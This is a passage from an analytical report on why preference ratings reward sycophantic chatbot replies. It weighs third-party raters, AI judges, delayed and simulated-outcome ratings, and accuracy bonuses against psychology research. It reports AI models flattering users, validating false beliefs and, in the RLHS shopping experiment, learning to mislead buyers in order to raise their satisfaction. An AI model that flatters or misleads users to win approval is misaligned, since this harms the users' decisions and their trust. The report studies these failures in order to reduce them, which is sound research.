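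Most of OpenAI's changes were meant to catch or counteract the effects of biased ratings, not to collect less biased ones. The company didn't say that it would stop training on thumbs ratings or ask anyone other than the user to judge the replies. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a later document that describes a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy. Such a reward has the same purpose as Shapira and colleagues' penalty and also depends on recognizing sycophancy reliably.

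Commercial pressure to please users continued. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

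### What the posts leave open about raters' motives

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but doesn't explain why. People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT are usually judging a reply to their own message, so many of them are author-raters. In its posts, OpenAI doesn't report how many of the rated replies discussed the user's work, conduct or beliefs, or whether flattery earned more approval in those conversations than in others.

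According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When a man who is furious with his brother gives a thumbs-up to a reply that takes his side, his rating doesn't show whether he wanted to think well of himself, believed he was right or found the reply comforting. Validating someone's doubts could even mean agreeing with his low opinion of himself, and self-verification would explain a preference for such a reply better than self-enhancement would.

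OpenAI changed several things at once, so its posts can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed either. To measure that, the company would need to train the same model with and without the signal. It could also compare how often people approved of unwarranted praise for their own writing with how often they approved of equally unwarranted praise for someone else's. It has published neither comparison, and outsiders don't have the ratings.

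## Ratings by third parties

If people who rate replies to their own prompts reward flattery because they want to think well of themselves, developers could ask somebody else to do the rating. Shapira and colleagues' "author-coupling conjecture" about such raters implies that this would help.

The conjecture rests on self-agreement, the tendency to favor a reply that matches one's own beliefs, not on vanity. If self-agreement is the cause, how much it helps to have strangers rate the replies depends on how many of them share the user's misconception. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the reply that endorses it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If one stranger in five holds the belief, strangers will choose that reply 40% of the time, half as often as users who hold the belief. If nine in ten hold it, strangers will choose that reply 75% of the time,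 so replacing users with strangers will barely reduce the bias.

If self-enhancement is the cause, the woman with the short story should choose praise more often than strangers who like her story just as much. Self-agreement would lead the self-doubting writer to choose the critical reply, whereas self-enhancement would lead her to choose the praising one.

Researchers could separate the effect of self-image from a writer's sincere opinion of her story by having writers swap stories. Each writer would judge the quality of her own story and another writer's, then rate replies to both. Because the same people would rate as authors and as strangers, differences in taste between people would cancel out. If writers chose praise more often for their own story than for one they considered equally good, self-image would be the likely reason.

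Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the conjecture. Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, comes close to allowing one. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one rater per prompt. But the project used preset prompts to compare raters with one another, so those ratings come from people who didn't write the prompts. Researchers would need to add ratings of this kind for the prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

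Having strangers rate the pairs would be fairly cheap. The project paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. If three strangers each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 mixed pairs, the work would take 150 hours and cost between $4,200 and $13,500. The margin of error on the difference between authors and strangers would be about 4 percentage points.

### Reasoning about other people's quarrels

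The best evidence that distance improves judgment comes from research on personal conflicts. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, tested whether people reason more wisely about other people's problems than their own, as King Solomon supposedly did. They measured wise reasoning by whether people recognized the limits of their knowledge, looked for compromise, considered other perspectives and saw several ways events might unfold.

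In the first of three experiments, 104 students in relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had admitted to cheating. Those who thought about their friend's relationship scored about one standard deviation higher on wise reasoning.

The second experiment, with 120 students, tested whether people could get the same benefit by taking an outsider's view of their own problem. Some students thought about the situation in the first person, asking themselves, "Why am I feeling this way?" Others used their own names and third-person pronouns. Students who thought about their own problem in the third person reasoned more wisely than those who used "I", and about as wisely as those who thought about a friend's problem.

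The third experiment asked 469 adults, aged either 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, about a different kind of betrayal. Taking an outsider's view helped again, but people who did so still scored slightly lower than people thinking about someone else's problem, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.071). The older adults were no wiser about their own problems than the younger ones.

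Grossmann and Kross say that taking an outsider's view eliminated the gap, but their evidence is too imprecise to show this. Combining their second and third experiments, they estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.98 to 1.28. That range includes a gap as large as the one in their first experiment.

The basic effect is also probably smaller than their first experiment suggests. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six articles, including four samples from Grossmann and Kross, and found that thinking about someone else's problem had an average advantage of 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, there is about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person thinking about someone else's conflict would reason more wisely than one thinking about their own.

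The advantage was 0.48 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. Such a gap can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, and Lin and colleagues did not check for that. They found a somewhat larger advantage in Western samples than in Chinese ones, but the difference could be due to chance. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* argues that culture may matter because people differ in how sharply they separate their own concerns from those of people close to them.

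These experiments have two limitations as evidence about preference data. Participants reasoned about imagined conflicts and did not rate any feedback. In the cheating scenario they were also the injured party, with no misconduct of their own to excuse, so the result may reflect hurt and anger more than a wish to think well of oneself. It is still relevant to the man who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother, because a rater who considers the brother's perspective should be more willing to choose a reply that defends him. It is less relevant to the short story, where there is nobody to compromise with.

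### Asking authors to take an outsider's view

Before paying outsiders to rate replies, developers could ask writers to judge the replies as an outsider would. A writer named Ruth, for example, might spend a minute asking herself, "What does Ruth need to know about this story?" before choosing a reply. At Community Alignment's rates, that minute would cost between about 50 cents and $1.50. Paying a stranger who needed 15 minutes to read the story would cost between $7 and $22.50 before the stranger rated anything.

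Ruth would also still know what she was trying to write, but she would keep her honest mistakes too. If she believes that her two brothers sound different, thinking of herself as "Ruth" won't make her hear them as a new reader does. The exercise should work better against a wish to be praised than against self-agreement, though it might weaken both if it makes her less certain of her opinion. It also suits paid raters better than people who click thumbs-up in the middle of a chat, few of whom would stop for a minute to talk about themselves by name.

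In the same research's third experiment, people who imagined themselves in their friend's place and used "I" reasoned less wisely than those who thought about the friend in the third person. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, and in the third it was clear only among the younger adults. Still, it is another reason not to tell third-party raters to imagine being the user, an instruction OpenAI gave some of InstructGPT's raters.

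### When strangers choose kindness over honesty

Strangers may prefer flattery out of kindness, even when their own pride isn't at stake. *Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025) studied this with a story about two cooks who had each made a bad dish. Kate took criticism well, and Amy took it badly. Four people gave the cooks feedback. One told both cooks the truth, and another told both that their dishes were good. The third, described as "sensitive", was honest with Kate and lied to Amy. The fourth, described as "inadequate", did the reverse.

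In the main experiment, 584 Americans chose one of the four to judge a dish. Some chose for themselves, some for another person, and some for a person who took criticism very personally.

| Who gives the feedback | Chosen for oneself | Chosen for another person | Chosen for a vulnerable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both cooks | 58.9% | 64.4% | 52.3% |
| Positive to both cooks | 16.8% | 12.4% | 22.3% |
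| Sensitive | 14.7% | 9.3% | 19.2% |
| Inadequate | 9.6% | 13.9% | 6.2% |

People chose the honest critic slightly more often for another person than for themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 200 people, and the margin of error on the difference was nearly 10 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out that the true difference is large enough to be useful. It showed more clearly that people chose the honest critic less often for someone vulnerable than for someone they knew nothing about.

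Sympathy can bias third-party ratings toward flattery because users often reveal that they are vulnerable. A writer might say that she is nervous about sharing her story, or that a previous rejection made her stop writing for a year. A stranger who reads this may choose the response that praises the story out of sympathy, just as the writer might choose it out of pride. Either choice would train the reward model to favor praise.

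But the experiment may underestimate the advantage of asking strangers. Participants chose a critic for an imaginary dish before anyone had criticized them, when it is easy to prefer honesty. In an additional study by Cantarero and Białek, 70% of 213 people chose the honest critic for themselves. Yet after trying three chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the participants most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Strangers' choices should change less when the criticism is real, because someone else is being criticized.

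Cantarero and Białek's first experiment, with 296 people, suggests that strangers' ratings also depend on the question they are asked. Participants rated the four critics' moral character on a seven-point scale that combined items such as "immoral–moral" and "merciless–empathetic". The critic who always gave praise averaged 5.2, and the honest one averaged 4.8. But participants trusted the honest critic much more (5.5 compared with 3.7). Strangers may therefore favor flattery when developers ask which reply is more caring, and accuracy when developers ask which reply the user should trust.

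Third parties can be blunt about other people's actions. In Cheng and colleagues' research on sycophantic advice, AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average than people did. But those people weren't choosing between two polite chatbot replies, a task that may make the kinder reply more tempting.

### What strangers don't know

A third-party rater may reject a good reply because she doesn't know what the writer wanted. For example, the writer may have made twin brothers in a story talk alike on purpose. A reply that criticizes their dialogue for this is then less useful than it seems, but only the writer knows that.

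*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) finds substantial disagreement between the emotions that writers said they had expressed in their own texts and the emotions that other people and AI models attributed to them. A sentence like "I got a cup of coffee" can express different feelings depending on who wrote it and why. The third parties' labels may also reflect their own backgrounds.

Authors know their own feelings best, but they are not the best judges of whether their endings work. Developers could therefore ask the writer to state what the story is for, who should read it and which effects she intended before she sees any replies, then ask strangers to judge which reply better serves those aims. The strangers should not see remarks such as "I'm really proud of this" or "please be gentle", which invite agreement or sympathy without helping anyone judge the story. Such remarks should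 stay in when the user is asking for comfort, because her feelings are then the point of the conversation.

Quarrels are harder for third parties to judge because the prompt gives only one side's account. A man who leaves out his own insults when he describes a fight with his brother can make the brother look unreasonable to any number of raters. His wish to think well of himself then biases the ratings through the prompt, even though he never rates a reply.

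Third-party raters also bring their own beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic, and that language datasets tend to reflect the views of Western, white, younger and college-educated people. Raters hired mostly from one such group may therefore share misconceptions.

Finally, strangers may be too harsh, either from envy, as in Chan and Sengupta's experiments with observers, or because they mistake severity for expertise. Choosing praise less often doesn't make someone a better judge. Suppose authors choose praise for 80% of good stories and 60% of weak ones, while strangers choose it for 60% of good stories and 40% of weak ones. If half the stories are good, both groups make the right choice 60% of the time. Strangers reward less flattery but also reject more deserved praise, so a test that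 included only weak stories would make them seem much better judges than the authors.

### Lay raters, experts and AI judges

Outsiders can agree fairly well on what counts as sycophancy if they have clear rules. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators used written guidelines to classify 48 conversations, and pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on average. However, two of the three had helped write the paper, so newly hired raters might agree less.

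Agreement also doesn't guarantee that raters notice subtle errors. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment chose corrections less often when a misconception was hard to recognize. An experienced fiction editor should be better than a lay reader at noticing that an ending depends on a coincidence, especially when a reply calls that ending "inevitable". This is an inference, because no experiments have compared editors with lay strangers as judges of flattering feedback.

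Shapira and colleagues suggest avoiding human raters' biases by taking feedback from explicit rules or AI models instead. An AI judge costs far less than an editor, and on some tasks it does about as well as people. For *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people and an AI judge graded answers to mathematical and medical questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the human majority was 0.70, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. When the judge disagreed with the majority, it was almost always marking wrong an answer that the majority had marked right.

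Flattery seems to be harder to recognize. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that their AI grader matched the verdicts of five experts on 92.9% of 99 test examples, but the researchers had picked those examples by hand. On replies from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, pairs of AI graders agreed only 71% to 78% of the time about whether a reply was inappropriately agreeable. One grader flagged 42% of the replies and another flagged 31%.

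The differences can be even larger. In one test in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), two AI judges rated the same replies, and one called 6.67% of them sycophantic while the other called 35.3% sycophantic. They seem to have disagreed about replies that hedge without endorsing or rejecting a false claim. The stricter judge also made plain mistakes, such as calling a reply sycophantic even though it corrected the belief that camels' humps store water.

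Two AI judges can also agree and both be wrong. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), GPT-5.3 scored its own replies to people seeking emotional support, and Qwen3.8-Max, another company's model, scored them again. The main conclusions were the same with either set of scores. This suggests that GPT-5.3 wasn't simply favoring its own work, but it doesn't suggest that a therapist would have agreed with either model.

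AI judges can favor flattery even though they have no work of their own to be proud of. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examines preferences that an AI model, Gemma, expressed while following the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to the preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper suggests preventing this by restricting which features of a reply can raise its score, but this only works for features that developers have thought to measure.

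The values developers tell an AI judge to prioritize can also affect whether it favors sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model how a judge who strongly prioritized a given value would choose between a sycophantic reply and an appropriate one. Across 20 scenarios, the model picked the sycophantic reply 90% of the time when the judge prioritized empathy and 55% of the time when it prioritized safety. The researchers chose values they expected to encourage sycophancy, so these figures don't describe AI judges in general. In their training experiment, the grading rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

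Experts could help developers choose an AI judge. Thomas and Craswell (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, collected careful feedback from people using a search engine, then selected the AI model and instructions that best matched it. The resulting labels were as accurate as those of human labelers, although rephrasing the instructions could change the results unpredictably. But matching users' judgments would also copy their bias toward flattery. A developer could instead pay editors to judge a few hundred pairs, including good stories as well as weak ones, and select the AI judge that best matched the editors.

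### Which biases strangers should remove

Using strangers as raters should remove the bias that comes from a writer's personal stake in feedback on her story. Strangers don't feel better about themselves when a chatbot praises the story, and they have no low opinion of her talent to confirm. They should also avoid most mistakes that are peculiar to her, such as thinking two brothers in the story sound distinct because she already knows which one is speaking. The improvement should therefore be largest for feedback on personal work, provided the strangers know what the writer was trying to do.

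Third-party raters will do much less about misconceptions that most people share, flattery too subtle for them to notice, or sympathy for a user who seems fragile. Developers need better-informed raters and more careful questions for those problems, whether or not the raters are third parties. Adding a few third parties to a large pool of authors also won't be enough if the combined ratings still favor agreement.

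Authors' ratings would still be worth collecting alongside strangers' ratings of the same replies. If an author chooses the praise and most strangers choose the criticism, the developer can check whether the author had a reason that the strangers missed. A consistent gap that remains after these checks would be the first direct measurement of how much authorship biases preference data.

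## Ratings given after a delay

Developers could also keep the writer as the rater but ask for her rating later. A month after a chatbot told her that her story was ready for magazines, she may simply have had time to reflect. Or she may have sent the story out and heard back, in which case she can give a hindsight rating, which takes into account the results of following the advice.

Giving people time to reflect has had mixed results on its own. In the experiments with human evaluators and flatterers, a little extra time made self-doubting people more willing to choose criticism, but a three-day wait made a flattering leaflet more effective. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful over three weeks of conversations. Waiting for consequences seems more promising, because the writer can learn something from them that she didn't know when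 she first read the reply.

### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), a way to collect hindsight ratings without making anyone wait. They argue that people who rate advice immediately are partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence that prediction. A shopper who hears from the chatbot that a television has 8K resolution expects to be happy with it, so she gives the chatbot a high rating whether or not the claim is true. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

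Their method works like this:

1. A user asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the user can't.
2. The user buys one of the products or decides against all three.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
4. A rater who knows the outcome compares this conversation with another one and picks the better.
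5. The developers train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

The world model has to simulate the outcome from the facts, not from what the chatbot said. Then the chatbot can't earn a better rating by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. An AI model acted as the rater. The researchers also scored how well each decision served the user, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

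In the shopping task, a small model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. It had learned to please the simulated shoppers while misleading them. The same model trained on hindsight ratings had a satisfaction score of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

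| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. An A/B test that relied on immediate ratings, as OpenAI's partly did, would have found almost no difference between them. Buyers' ratings probably fell by more than the average drop from 3.74 to 2.65, because the average includes people who bought nothing and learned nothing new.

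The participants in this experiment tested chatbots already trained on an AI's ratings. The experiment shows that people change their ratings when they see a bad outcome, but it didn't test whether training on real people's hindsight ratings would work equally well.

The study also didn't involve anyone's self-image. The researchers chose the requirement, nobody could dispute whether the television had 8K resolution, and a disappointed buyer could blame the chatbot. If a magazine rejects the writer's story, she can blame the magazine. To blame the chatbot's praise, she has to accept that the story is weak, which she didn't want to believe.

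Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings covering a long enough period approach those of a rater who could see every consequence. Suppose each month's consequences count for 90% as much as those of the month before. After one month, up to 90% of what matters could still lie ahead. After 12 months, up to 0.9¹², or about 28%, could still lie ahead. However, the proof assumes that raters judge the consequences they have seen correctly, apart from random mistakes, whereas a writer who always blames the magazine makes the same mistake each time.

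### What Claude's users approved of

Conversations about people's own lives provide some evidence on this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI model to assess whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Examples include Claude agreeing that strangers are spying on someone, calling a partner "toxic", and writing a breakup message for the user to send.

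Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these got a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was well below average where the researchers found signs that users had actually made value judgments or taken actions that weren't really their own. In a separate sample, some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

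In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes a reversal in which users like such exchanges in the moment but tend to rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. This comparison offers only limited support for hindsight ratings because it is partly circular. Expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these conversations, so the sample was bound to include many unhappy users and was less likely to include people who acted on Claude's advice and were pleased with the result. The researchers also didn't compare the same person's ratings before and after acting.

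The exception, which is more informative, is that users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. In the separate sample, such users had ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, yet most still believed what Claude had confirmed. The man who is furious with his brother could react the same way. If Claude tells him that his brother is manipulative and he cuts off contact, he may take his brother's angry reply as proof that Claude was right.

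Many of these false beliefs concerned other people's thoughts or intentions, so self-image can't explain all the approval. Still, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. The result suggests that even serious consequences won't correct a rating if the user doesn't see them as evidence against the reply.

Users seemed to prefer potentially harmful replies, but Anthropic's own preference model, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Picking from more replies did not much change the rate of potentially harmful ones. A reward model therefore doesn't have to reproduce the bias in thumbs ratings, although this one didn't select against potentially harmful replies either.

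### Student ratings and later grades

Universities have long asked students to rate teaching before the students know how useful it will be. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared such ratings with later results at the US Air Force Academy, using the records of 10,534 students.

The academy is unusually well suited to this comparison. It assigns students to professors at random, so the best students can't all choose the same one. Everyone taking a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. Students also have to take the later courses that build on calculus, whatever their major and however good or bad their calculus professor was.

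Calculus professors whose students did well in the course tended to get better student evaluations, but on average their students did worse in later courses. The professors who prepared students best for those later courses tended to get worse evaluations. One professor ranked last for students' later achievement but sixth for evaluations and seventh for results in the calculus course.

Carrell and West point out that professors saw the exams in advance and had to decide how much time to spend on material that would raise scores but have little lasting value. Students may then have mistaken a good grade for a good understanding of calculus. An earned grade isn't flattery, so this is evidence that early ratings can reward the wrong thing, not that students were protecting their self-image.

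The negative relationship between evaluations and later achievement was found in calculus courses. In an earlier version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West described evaluations only as poor predictors of later achievement. Even this weaker finding is discouraging for developers who hope to fix the problem by changing the question. The evaluation form asked students how much they had learned, the kind of question that seemed to favor the challenging chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment.

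Carrell and West didn't ask students to rate their calculus professors again after the later courses. A student struggling with aeronautics might have blamed his calculus professor, his aeronautics professor or himself. The study therefore supports using later results, but not necessarily later ratings.

Developers could do the same for feedback on writing. They would randomly give each writer either the praising or the critical reply, let everyone revise, and have editors judge the new drafts without knowing which reply each writer had received. This would show which kind of feedback helped more, without relying on the writers' memory or pride.

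### How bad news fades in a month

If developers rely on later ratings, memory becomes a problem. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) tested how the effect of feedback on people's beliefs changes over time when they learn nothing new. Participants, most of them students in Bonn, took an intelligence test and estimated the chance that they ranked in the top half of a group of ten. They then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of the group. Some gave a new estimate that day, and others a month later.

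| Feedback | Average change in estimate, same day | Average change in estimate, one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | +10.8 points | +11.1 points |
| Mostly negative | −14.2 points | −3.8 points |

The effect of good news lasted, while nearly three-quarters of the effect of bad news disappeared. Each participant was compared with three randomly chosen people, so Zimmermann could compare participants of the same rank who had received different news. The difference remained, so worse memory among weaker performers doesn't fully explain it. Waiting 15 minutes had no detectable effect on either group.

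This could reverse a rating. Suppose the writer is 60% sure that her story works, and criticism affects her as much as bad news affected the average participant. Her confidence falls to about 46% on the day she reads the criticism and recovers to about 56% a month later. If she approves of criticism that she thinks is more likely right than wrong, she will give the critical reply a thumbs-up that day and a thumbs-down a month later, although her story hasn't changed.

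Other participants were asked to recall their feedback after a month and won €2 if they were right. About 91% of those with positive feedback recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those with negative feedback. A quarter of those with negative feedback answered "I don't recall", which gave up any chance of the reward, even by guessing. On an unrelated test of memory for numbers, only one person in 45 gave that answer. Participants with negative feedback seem to have avoided thinking about it. They also remembered less about the intelligence test, but not about unrelated parts of the session.

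When Zimmermann raised the reward to €50 without warning, 77% of people with negative feedback recalled it correctly, compared with 85% of those with positive feedback, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Many of those who had seemed to forget must still have had the memory and needed a large enough reward to retrieve it.

In another version, Zimmermann told participants right after the feedback that they would estimate their rank again in a month and that their earnings would depend on accuracy. A month later, negative feedback still lowered their estimates by an average of 15.8 points. The announcement seems to have kept people from suppressing the bad news.

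Developers could therefore tell writers in advance that they will return to the replies and that accuracy will count. They should also show both replies again at the time of rating, so that writers don't have to remember the criticism. These steps wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a writer who has regained her confidence may reread the criticism with new objections in mind.

Repeated feedback on real results doesn't always correct overconfidence either. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly for rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. The managers still remembered their past performance too favorably and overestimated their future performance. Managers who made one of these mistakes tended to make the other too.

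### When a delay should help

Delaying a rating should make it more accurate if the writer learns more from what happens in the meantime than she forgets.

Suppose her story is weak, and the critical reply comes from a chatbot whose verdicts are right 75% of the time. The criticism should divide her odds that the story is good by 3. If 73% of that effect fades in a month, as in Zimmermann's experiment, her odds rise again by a factor of 3^0.73, or about 2.2. (This is approximate, because it treats fading measured in probabilities as fading in odds.) To make up for the fading, whatever happens during the month has to divide her odds by at least 2.2. A new verdict would do that if it were right at least 69% of the time.

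A magazine's form rejection is far too weak to make up for what faded. Suppose a magazine rejects 95% of good stories and 99% of weak ones. A rejection then divides the odds that her story is good by only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. A writer who dismisses a rejection because "magazines reject everybody" is therefore mostly right. It would take about 20 independent rejections to make up the difference.

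A more informative outcome could work much better. For example, five readers who don't know the writer could each try to identify which brother is speaking in a page of unlabeled dialogue. If they do no better than chance, she will find it hard to keep believing that the brothers sound different. Like a television's resolution, this result bears directly on what the reply claimed and leaves little room for argument.

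Forgetting criticism does less damage when the criticism was wrong. A writer who lets go of an unfair comment about a good story will probably give the comment the low rating it deserves. A developer who tested delayed ratings only on good stories could therefore conclude that waiting improves raters' judgment, when it had only made them favor praise more.

The writer also needs to see an outcome whichever reply she follows. If she believes the praise and sends the story off, she gets an answer, but if she believes the criticism and puts the story away, she never finds out that the criticism saved her from 20 rejections. Similarly, the shoppers who bought nothing never learned whether they had avoided a mistake. Hindsight ratings could then penalize bad praise without rewarding good criticism. A real writer can't follow both replies with the same unrevised story, but a simulation can show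 her what would probably have happened in each case.

A simulated shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but for creative work, a simulated editor can only give another opinion of the story, which the writer can dismiss as easily as she dismissed the first one. The simulated editor may also be too generous. Hiding the chatbot's reply from the editor prevents the reply from influencing the editor's opinion, but if the editor likes every story, praise will still seem justified. Developers would have to check simulated editors against real ones, as they would any AI judge.

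### Dropout, luck and invisible outcomes

Many people who rate a reply today won't come back in a month, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 writers receive praise for weak stories, and 100 of them get published anyway. If 60% of the published writers return to rate the reply, but only 20% of the others do, the developer gets ratings from 60 published writers and 180 unpublished ones. Published writers then give 25% of the ratings, although they are only 10% of the original group, so the praise looks better than it was.

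Researchers can prevent most of this dropout by paying people to return. In Zimmermann's first two groups with a month's gap, 159 of the 161 people completed the second part. He withheld all payment until then, sent two email reminders and let people who missed the session finish online. Participants also knew they would receive at least €25 for attending both sessions, an incentive that someone who clicks thumbs-up in the middle of a chat doesn't have.

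It can also be hard to tell how much the reply contributed to what followed. The writer may have shown her story to friends, rewritten the ending and happened to reach an editor who likes that kind of story. Assigning replies at random and averaging over many writers removes these influences, but can require a large study. If critical feedback raised the chance of publication from 4% to 5%, researchers would need nearly 7,000 writers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer if they used blind scores from editors, since every story gets a score.

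Waiting for real outcomes is also slow compared with the pace at which developers release models, and simulating outcomes avoids the wait. Ratings collected a month after OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o could have helped train a later model, but they would have arrived long after the company withdrew the update.

Some outcomes never become visible. If the chatbot tells the man that he was right to shout at his brother, and the two stop speaking, he won't find out how his brother would have responded to an apology. He may give the reply the same thumbs-up a year later because he has no evidence that it harmed him.

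## Ratings with stakes or accountability for the rater

Someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up loses nothing if the reply was wrong. Developers could give raters a stake in their choices by paying them to pick the more accurate reply, making them explain their choices to someone, or having them act on the replies they chose.

### When a bonus changes the choice

Suppose the writer thinks there is a probability q that the critical reply is the accurate one, and a developer pays her a bonus b for picking the accurate reply. Picking the criticism earns her q × b on average, while picking the praise earns (1 − q) × b. The difference is b(2q − 1), so she picks the critical reply if

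b(2q − 1) > the pleasure of choosing praise

with the pleasure measured in money. If q is 0.7 and the bonus is $1, the gain is $0.40. She will then pick the criticism unless choosing the praise is worth more than 40 cents to her.

In this table, choosing the praise is worth 25 cents to the writer. The table shows what she would gain by picking the criticism and which reply she would pick.

| Her belief that the criticism is accurate (q) | $0.20 bonus | $1 bonus | $5 bonus |
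|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +$0.08, praise | +$0.40, criticism | +$2.00, criticism |
| 0.55 | +$0.02, praise | +$0.10, praise | +$0.50, criticism |
| 0.4 | −$0.04, praise | −$0.20, praise | −$1.00, praise |

As the bottom row shows, a larger bonus gives the writer more reason to choose flattery if her wish to think well of herself, or an honest mistake, has already pushed q below one half. The writer who started out 80% sure of her dialogue was still 63% sure after reading the criticism, so q was 0.37, and a $1 bonus would favor the praise by 26 cents. A bonus can stop people from choosing against their own judgment, but they need evidence, such as the chatbot's record on earlier stories, to change that judgment.

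Researchers could still use a bonus to find out why writers choose praise, by offering it to half of them at random. If those writers chose the criticism much more often than the rest, many must have suspected that it was right and picked the praise because they liked it. If a generous bonus made little difference, the writers probably believed the praise.

The bonus would be a poor way to correct the self-doubting writer with a good story. She thinks the criticism is accurate, so the bonus gives her another reason to pick it.

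### Betting on a flattering self-estimate

Whether a bonus would work therefore depends on whether people believe the flattering things they say about themselves. Williams and Gilovich (2008) used bets to test this in *Do people really believe they are above average?* Participants estimated their percentile rank on a personality test, then chose between betting that they had scored at least as high as a random other participant and betting on a random drawing with matched odds. For example, someone who put herself at the 70th percentile would choose between betting on herself and a drawing with a 70% chance of winning.

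A participant who privately doubted her estimate should have preferred the drawing. On average, participants were indifferent between the two, and a slight change in the drawing's odds made them switch. Williams and Gilovich concluded that people truly believe their inflated self-ratings. This suggests that bonuses for accuracy may do little to correct them, which agrees with the experiments on intelligence and looks, where paying for accuracy didn't remove the bias.

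However, people may enjoy betting on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* argues that bets like these overstate what people believe by an estimated 18%, partly because people like to feel in control of the result. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of doing well would bet as if it were about 71%.

Writers offered a bonus for correctly judging feedback on their own stories are also betting on themselves. If the same overstatement applied here, a writer who thought the praise had a 45% chance of being accurate would act as if the chance were 53%, and pick it. The bonus would then add a new reason to choose praise.

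Simmons and Massey (2012) call the wider evidence on paying for accuracy mixed. One earlier study found people more optimistic about hypothetical events than about real ones, which suggests that consequences can reduce optimism. Simmons and Massey also note that the experiments in which optimism persisted had offered only modest rewards. Many labeling projects could afford only a few cents per comparison, which would also be a weak incentive.

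### Explaining a rating to someone

Having to defend a judgment can be unpleasant enough to affect it, even without payment. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) had students write one-page essays on whether the United States should explore Mars or Saturn, then grade their own work on qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness. Before grading, some students learned that they would have to justify their grades to a reviewer, while the others learned that their grades would be confidential.

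| Experiment | Students | Scale | Average grade if accountable | Average grade if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 1 to 9 | 6.31 | 6.82 |
| 2 | 82 | 1 to 11 | 7.71 | 9.43 |
| 3 | 150 | 1 to 11 | 7.21 | 8.27 |
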